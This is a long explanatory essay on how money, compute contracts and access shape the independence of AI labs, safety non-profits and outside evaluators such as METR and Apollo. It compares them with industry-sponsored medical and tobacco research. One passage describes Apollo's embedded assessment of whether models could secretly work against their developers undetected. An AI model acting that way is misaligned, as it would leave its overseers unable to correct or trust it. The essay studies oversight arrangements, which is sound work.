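OpenAI's restructuring closed on 28 October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. With other investors' contributions, the total investment reached $41 billion.

SoftBank's condition concerned ownership rather than research topics. OpenAI had capped investors' returns to keep investors from overriding its mission, but the caps were probably too high to have much effect. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". Removing the caps may therefore have changed OpenAI's incentives less than it appeared to. Still, SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on a change to safeguards that OpenAI had designed to limit funders' influence.

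### How Amazon and Google finance Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they feared that its commercial turn after Microsoft's investment would endanger its safety work. Anthropic now depends on several suppliers, most of which are also investors in it. The table's figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), with two exceptions. The minimum for Google is the higher figure from an amended prospectus, reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the figure for Microsoft's investment comes from Quartz (2026).

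| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in Anthropic | About $18 billion | About $23 billion | $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 |
| Further money, with conditions | Up to $15 billion | $20 billion | None reported |
| Minimum Anthropic must spend on computing | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |

Accounts of Amazon's investment differ. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* gives $13 billion invested and another $20 billion available, the same $33 billion total as the table. The lower figure probably leaves out a first conditional payment of $5 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced the $20 billion in April as possible future investment, while Amazon added that it was "tied to certain commercial milestones".

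According to Mint, Amazon pays Anthropic in tranches of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google's money depends on performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found from the published contracts that these can be revenue targets. The numbers are blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the targets are to meet.

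A revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to use its chips to serve customers rather than to do research that earns nothing. This reason has weakened since November 2026, when Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in connection with its listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about three times the $35 billion that Amazon and Google could still withhold. But $26 billion of it came from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, so some of the new money also came from suppliers.

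The minimum purchases could put more pressure on Anthropic than the tranches. If it spent only $80 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would have to pay the other $30 billion anyway. It cannot cancel the contract unless Amazon commits a serious breach. If Anthropic halved its use of Amazon's computers to slow its growth for safety reasons, it would lose the revenue from those machines but save very little money. The same terms could help safety researchers if Anthropic had machines it did not need for customers, because running experiments on them would cost almost nothing extra.

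Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and offers it up to $42 billion in financing that, like credits, Anthropic cannot spend freely. Anthropic can issue notes to Broadcom in place of rent, but can never draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. They let Anthropic use the chips now, but unlike credits, they leave it with a growing debt to its supplier.

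### Votes and alternatives

Anthropic has tried to keep its suppliers out of its decisions. The Next Web reported that Google has no voting shares, board seat or board observer. Amazon's position is the same. The contracts limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each company can waive its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

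These rules prevent a supplier from voting to change Anthropic's research, but OpenAI's experience shows that they are not enough to protect a lab's autonomy. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 either. It had power because it supplied OpenAI's computers, had not yet paid out all of its investment, and could hire OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic is better protected because it has several suppliers. Its minimum purchases from the three cloud companies give a concentration index of about 0.38, compared with 1 for OpenAI in 2023. The suppliers also have a lot to lose if they cut Anthropic off. Amazon built a large data centre campus for Anthropic, and its roughly 9% stake in the company would be worth well over $100 billion at the valuation Anthropic reached on its first day of trading.

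The index probably understates Anthropic's dependence. Amazon and Google each have their own chips, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". Anthropic also relies on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has at times been unable to meet demand, so several suppliers could run short at the same time. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models while offering their own. A supplier unhappy with Anthropic could therefore promote a rival model without cutting Anthropic's supply of chips.

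### Universities and donated compute

University researchers rarely have contracts like these. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied about 170,000 papers from computer science conferences. It found that large companies and elite universities had become more prominent in AI research since 2012, when methods that need a lot of compute became popular, while less prestigious universities had become less prominent.

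*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) gives newer figures on the computing power available to academics. Most of the 50 researchers surveyed, from 35 institutions, could use between one and eight AI chips for days at a time, though the sample is too small to give a reliable average for universities worldwide. Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what academics could do with so few chips. They trained a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days on four chips that were newer or better used than the originals, whereas its developers had taken three days on 64 chips. Academics can therefore train small models if they are willing to wait.

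The largest companies spend far more on compute than universities do. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A three-year research grant of $3 million would have covered an hour and a half of that spending. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, but a university would still be far behind if Anthropic used only a hundredth of its compute for research.

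Public schemes can narrow the gap in computing power without making a laboratory dependent on one company. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers, or for credits and equipment that companies donate. An allocation works much like a project grant. The government can widen the choice of suppliers, but the companies decide how much they donate and whether to continue.

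Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free use of Google's AI chips. In return, Google expects them to share their work, for example in papers or open-source code, and to report how well the chips performed. An obligation to publish limits autonomy much less than a supplier's right to block publication would. But a project may still have to pay for other cloud services, and a group that writes its programs for these chips will have more work to do if it later changes supplier.

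## Outside AI safety groups and their donors

Most AI safety groups outside universities and companies depend on donations, most of which come from one donor. If a university group loses its donated chips, the university still pays its salaries, but these groups have no parent institution to do that.

### Where the donations come from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave about $400 million to AI safety work that year. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table compares it with other donors, using estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers.

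| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Others | $29 million | 5% | $50 million | 3% |

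The shares exclude government funding and AI companies' spending on their own teams. Some money may be counted twice, because these funders sometimes give through one another. The $400 million covers only Coefficient's published grants. The forecasts for 2026 are less certain, because Longview, which advises wealthy donors, had moved about $177 million by June and the guide just doubles that figure. If the forecasts are right, the concentration index will fall from about 0.54 to 0.38, but Coefficient will still give more than all the others combined.

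Coefficient Giving wants other donors to share the cost. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that it changed its name to signal that it now works with many donors, and reports that money from sources other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, more than doubled in 2025.

A group's list of funders can look more varied than it is. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center began in 2019 with $55 million from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. If Coefficient cut back, FAR.AI might lose some of its money from both.

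Much of Coefficient's money comes with few restrictions. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Epoch, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received $26.1 million from Coefficient in 2026. About 87% of this, or $22.7 million, was general support, which works much like a block grant. The rest was for computing and a public tracker of data centres. Epoch can therefore choose most of its own projects, although few other donors could replace a grant as large as its general support.

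Few people decide where the money goes. The funders in the guide employ about 110 staff on AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that most of this money is held up by the tiny number of advisers. The staff numbers support this, though a recruitment appeal has reason to stress a shortage. If an adviser turns a group down, the next donor it approaches may rely on the same adviser.

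Manifund, a small funding platform, tries to spread funding decisions among more people by giving individuals budgets to hand out. It argues that these individuals move faster than large funders and find projects that large funders miss. *Regranting in 2026*, its fundraising appeal, gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four such people. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Hardly any other funder could have paid for that expansion.

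### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several of these donors have also invested in the companies that safety groups study. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the May 2021 round in which Anthropic raised its first $124 million. The other investors Anthropic named included Moskovitz; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic; and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation, Schmidt Sciences, also funds safety research.

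Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation on its first day of trading, a 0.8% stake would be worth $16 billion, ignoring dilution from any shares issued since the estimate. If a damning safety report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, a stake that size would lose $160 million in value.

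Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. This answers the charge of greed, but the foundation can give away more if its shares rise in value, so its grantees also have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success. They may never think about it, and a donor who cares about safety may well want Anthropic's faults exposed. But an evaluator funded by such a donor is less detached from the company than it appears from its accounts.

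Protos reported a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos did not check the claim. METR's published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. METR bars donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but not from investors in those companies. None of this shows that a donor has tried to influence a review.

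The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba also runs the team that funds the foundation's AI safety work. A group that took the foundation's money to study OpenAI's models would be in much the same position as the Munich institute that Facebook paid to study the ethics of AI.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

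In November 2022 safety groups learned the risk of depending on a single fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund had let more than 100 outsiders recommend grants from budgets it gave them, but all the money came from FTX and the people who had grown rich from it.

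On 10 November, while FTX's customers were trying to get their deposits back, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees had hired people and planned projects around money they would not receive.

Some also had to worry about money they had already received. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made while insolvent if it got nothing of similar value in return, as is typical of donations. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. In 2023 FTX's new managers sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, concerning $6.5 million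 that FTX had paid it.

If a donor promised a group $1 million and went bankrupt after paying half, which the group had spent on salaries, the group would need $500,000 to finish the work and might need another $500,000 to repay the estate. Under the publication condition, money that has arrived counts as safe. That is usually right, but a grantee can have to repay a grant from a bankrupt donor. A cautious grantee therefore had good reason to stop spending even the money already in its bank account.

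Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered quick grants. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on the long-term future, because it had to decide how much its own money could cover. Many groups would normally have turned to Open Philanthropy if another donor failed, and they all needed it in the same month.

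The FTX fund stopped paying because FTX collapsed, regardless of what grantees had found or said about Bankman-Fried, so p in the publication condition was zero. The collapse still interrupted research and put jobs at risk, because the grantees needed the money and could not easily replace it. By Emerson's reasoning, it also gave Open Philanthropy more power over the remaining groups, since they had one fewer funder to turn to, though nobody at Open Philanthropy had sought this.

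### Evaluators that refuse the developers' money

Donations can still make an evaluator financially independent of the companies it examines. METR, the clearest case, says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Most of its funding is donated by foundations and individuals. It also receives money from the UK government's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

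METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools philanthropists' money. RAND (2024) announced that the project had committed about $38 million to METR and RAND, a research organisation, for joint work on testing AI models. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024). By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Protos doubles this to an annual rate of $142 million, but the commitments may pay for several years of work.

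METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains the policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR has to judge the arguments that developers make for the safety of their own models, and readers must be able to trust its judgment. The policy also makes it harder to hire. These arguments increasingly depend on how a developer trained its model, so METR needs people who could work for the developers, and it has to use donations to compete with the salaries they would earn there.

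Barnes also admitted to conflicting incentives. METR was then open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as these made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. It has since stopped taking them. The other conflict remains because developers still give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which work much like compute credits and let it run their models without paying.

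METR could probably replace most of the free tokens with cash, since any customer can pay to use a public model. It cannot buy access to an unreleased model, a record of the model's private reasoning or an interview with the people who trained it, because only the developer can provide these. In the publication condition, an evaluator's R therefore includes future access as well as money, and for access A is close to zero. Even with $71 million in the bank, METR might be unable to do its work if a developer stopped answering its emails.

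### How access shapes reports

METR had very little independence in its early work. In 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in informal pilots. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited either model. The work was covered by confidentiality agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

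The access could also lapse. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post, observed that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since those tests. The companies had never promised to invite METR back, so they could let its access lapse without dismissing it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* shows that METR knew this was a weakness and wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access, which it did not yet have.

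Later agreements gave METR more control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier contracts had required METR to submit reports for approval. But any of the four could have withdrawn for any reason before agreeing to the use of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part.

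METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced both the option to leave silently and its own reluctance to fight over redactions. It sometimes left out of the report an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An honest evaluator might cut such a claim anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much the relationship mattered. METR stands by its conclusions, and its unusual frankness about this influence suggests that it wasn't only trying to please the companies.

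The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face followed a similar course. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and edited the report. Because they were already worried about future investigations, including ones at other companies, OpenAI had no need to threaten them.

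Publishing drafts is one way to limit this pressure. After Anthropic revised a risk report that METR had reviewed, METR (2026) released both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see where METR changed its mind. They can see less of METR's dealings with companies in general. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its funding and its relationships with developers as well as to unreleased models. METR needs some secrecy to get access at all, but that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company quietly refuses access.

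### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access and publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But by early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

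The companies' main argument was that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but leave the evaluator with fewer alternatives, making it more dependent on its host. Another proposal was to have company employees watch evaluators at work, which could make staff less willing to speak openly. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately characterise all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

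On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have desks and computers at the company and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

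Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic's reason for waiting is that new evaluators first have to learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. But this means SecureBio is writing its review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to expand its access and rights, which puts it in a position similar to that of a grantee awaiting a renewal decision.

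Anthropic chose METR and supplies the offices and equipment, while METR's donors pay its staff. Reuters did not report any notice period or limit on Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Such a term would matter most in a serious dispute. Removing METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that it has promised not to interfere, but it could more easily let the arrangement expire.

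Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, enough access, freedom to publish and independence from the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that independence means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR owns no shares and takes no payment, but it is not fully independent operationally because it needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building.

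The consultancy Accenture is a harder case. Its AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The money isn't a fee for evaluation, and $1 billion is a small part of Accenture's business. Still, Faculty would be examining a company in a very large commercial partnership with its parent, and an honest but damaging report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation was worth.

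Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator chooses the examiner and the bank cannot remove them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI will supply the models, training records and computing power they need.

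Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can conclude. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter, since Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

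This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it is a serious restriction when a developer's own staff are the only witnesses to a problem. They may already be nervous, since one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how he talked to METR.

TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets the access its task requires rather than the general access an employee has. This limits evaluators' autonomy, since one who finds a surprising clue leading to another part of the company has to ask before following it, much as a research group has to ask before moving money between budget lines.

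OpenAI selected the four assessors. It is less clear who pays Apollo for these four months or who could end them early. Apollo could lose its access even if donors pay, and it could also lose income if OpenAI pays a fee. Four months is short enough for everyone to be thinking about the next invitation.

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that sets minimum conditions for such work, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation most directly addresses the risk of dismissal, but the letter is not enforceable.

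### Legal requirements and shared funds

A law can at least require developers to use evaluators. Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, a bill that Anthropic supported. A developer that must be audited by law can no longer quietly drop out when an assessment goes badly. But if it can choose and pay its own auditor, as companies normally do for their accounts, it can still replace one whose report it dislikes. Experiments described in a later section suggest that who pays the auditor matters a great deal.

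Access also needs a legal definition. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They find that evaluators often get very little time and limited access and information, which makes their results less reliable. A developer could meet a vague requirement by giving an evaluator a few days with a finished model.

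The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei now calls for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. A developer then couldn't avoid the consequences of an evaluator's findings by ending a contract. It would also have much more reason to care who the evaluator was, so the agency would need to control the choice.

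Shared funds are another way to separate research groups from individual companies. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's supporters, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. No single company can cancel a grant from such a fund, although the companies together can let its money run out. Britain's AI Security Institute set up a similar scheme in 2025, the Alignment Project, whose first £15 million came from partners that included Anthropic and Amazon. The institute, rather than the industry, runs project selection. A grantee that criticises Anthropic has less to fear under this arrangement than if Anthropic funded it directly, but it would still have to ask Anthropic for access to an unreleased model.

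## How dependence changes what is studied and published

A funder can change research when researchers choose a topic, design a study, interpret the results, or decide whether and when to publish. The table shows each stage for a hypothetical laboratory that studies obesity with money from a maker of sweet drinks.

| Effect | What the laboratory does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Studies exercise instead of sugar | A change in the same researchers' topics after they took the money |
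| Design | Compares the company's drink with a sweeter one instead of water | Different comparisons, doses or measures in funded and unfunded studies of the same question |
| Interpretation | Finds that drinkers gained weight and calls the gain "modest" | A mismatch between results and conclusions, judged by readers who don't know the funder |
| Suppression or delay | Never publishes the result, or waits four years | A list of studies begun, checked against those published; letters and contracts |

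Most research on sponsorship counts how often funded studies favour the funder. Study design, interpretation and the suppression of results can all raise that count, so researchers can't use it to distinguish between them. The count also doesn't measure funders' influence on the choice of topic, because it includes only studies that were carried out.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

The best measurements come from medicine, where trials are plentiful and most reports declare who paid. In 2017, Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. The updated review includes 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and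 the Body of Medical Science*.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

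The risk ratio is the share of manufacturer-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of independent studies with it. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty in the estimate, gives a range of 59 to 69. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies' results could have been much more favorable to the product than independent studies' results, or somewhat less favorable.

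The last row is the most direct evidence of an effect on interpretation. If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. But only six papers measured this, and the interval almost reaches 1, the value for no difference.

Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The standard checks for bias did not detect whatever skewed the sponsored studies' results.

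A similar pattern appears in nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among 35 experiments, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19. If sponsorship made no difference, all seven unfavourable results would fall among those 19 by chance less than 1% of the time. Drinks makers could have designed experiments that were less likely to produce bad results, or left bad results unpublished, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

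### Choosing the comparison

A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate but of little help to a doctor choosing between two companies' drugs. Some of the difference in results between industry-funded and other trials also has an innocent explanation, since a company has good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising.

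*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) compared commercially funded trials with other trials of similar questions, using 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses. The study calculated a ratio that falls below 1 when commercially funded trials report larger benefits than the others. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the study found no clear exaggeration.

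A preplanned analysis split the studies into two groups. Those that looked only at whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those that looked at whether the company could have influenced the trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). At a ratio of 0.88, if independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of dying to 50% of what they would otherwise be, trials at high risk of company influence would report a cut to about 44%.

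This result comes closer than anything in the Cochrane review to measuring autonomy separately from money. It suggests that company funding affects a trial's results much less when the company leaves the researchers alone. Nejstgaard and colleagues want others to confirm the result because it differs from earlier work. Companies may also keep control of the trials they are most worried about, and those trials might differ in other ways.

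Tobacco companies' internal documents show how a sponsor can use a study's design to its advantage. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) examined research that the industry had cited since 1996 to argue against workplace smoking bans. The study, which combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, had concluded that people inhaled less secondhand smoke at work than at home. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) later wrote in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, a reply to one of the study's researchers, Roger Jenkins, that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds originated the study and kept substantial control of it.

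Suppose smoke exposure averages 10 units in workplaces without smoking restrictions, 2 in workplaces with them and 8 in smokers' homes. If the two kinds of workplace are equally common, workplaces average 6 and look safer than smokers' homes. Every measurement is correct, but averaging the workplaces together hides the benefit of the restrictions the company was fighting.

### Reviews of passive smoking

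Review articles are a good place to look for funders' effects on interpretation, because their writers work from evidence that others have already gathered. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors rated the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing. Barnes and Bero counted authors as tied to the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

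Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of those. After the researchers accounted for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of this conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with industry ties as for authors without them (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an author without ties had a 10% chance of calling passive smoking harmless, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 88.4 would raise the chance to about 91%. Even the bottom of the interval would raise it to 65%, so the difference is very large, though the study is too small to measure it precisely.

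None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so a reader who trusted a review because it was peer-reviewed or looked well made would have had no warning. The study cannot show whether the industry's money changed these authors' minds, because the industry may have invited people who already doubted the danger.

### Boots and the thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare the drug with three competing versions. Both sides expected the study to show that Synthroid was better. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, describes in detail what followed.

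The company paid $250,000, and Dong's team gave 22 women each of the four drugs in random order for six weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). By the end of 1990 the team had found all four equivalent. It estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year.

Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days earlier. Her contract barred her from publishing data "without written consent from Flint Laboratories". The university prohibited such clauses but had not checked hers, and its lawyers now said it would not defend the researchers if Boots sued.

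Boots could not have stopped the study by withholding money, because it had already paid for the work. In the publication condition, R was therefore zero for this grant. Boots's power came from the consent clause and the prospect of a lawsuit. Boots also had a lot at stake because it was selling its drugs business, which the chemical company BASF bought for $1.4 billion in March 1995 and merged into a subsidiary called Knoll.

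That summer, company researchers published Dong's data without acknowledging her team, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They adjusted for the patients' initial hormone levels and reached the opposite conclusion. Dong's team had rejected this adjustment, partly because it produced negative amounts of the hormone.

Carter Eckert, the president of the merged company, said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. The scientific objection had some substance, since Rennie accepts that an important hormone level varied in individual patients even though the averages matched. That variation might matter to someone changing drugs, but Boots could have raised this in a published reply. After bad publicity and pressure from the Food and Drug Administration, Knoll dropped its opposition in November 1996, and JAMA published the paper unchanged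 the following April.

Few cases are as extreme as Dong's. In a survey that the Los Angeles Times reported the same day, nearly 20% of 2,167 researchers said they had delayed publishing a paper by at least six months, but none described interference that serious. Their reasons included patent applications and ownership disputes as well as unwelcome findings, so the share who delayed a paper to suppress its findings must be lower.

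### Topics in technology research

The tobacco industry also steered researchers away from some questions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the people who controlled grants from the industry's research council, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Much of that research was good, and a reader who checked each paper for bias might have found none.

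Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether large technology companies could have similar influence over research on AI ethics. They found 49 computer science professors at four leading North American universities who had published on AI ethics between 2015 and April 2020. Funding information was available for 33 of them. Of these, 19 had received money directly from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and 32 had some financial tie, counting internships and doctoral fellowships.

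The 58% and 97% figures leave out the 16 professors whose funding is unknown. If none of the 16 had received direct funding, the first figure would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. In the same tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding (also 58%) had received money directly from companies. Companies therefore funded ethics specialists about as often as their AI colleagues, and the count is no evidence that they singled out their likely critics. The count also treats one old award the same as yearly support.

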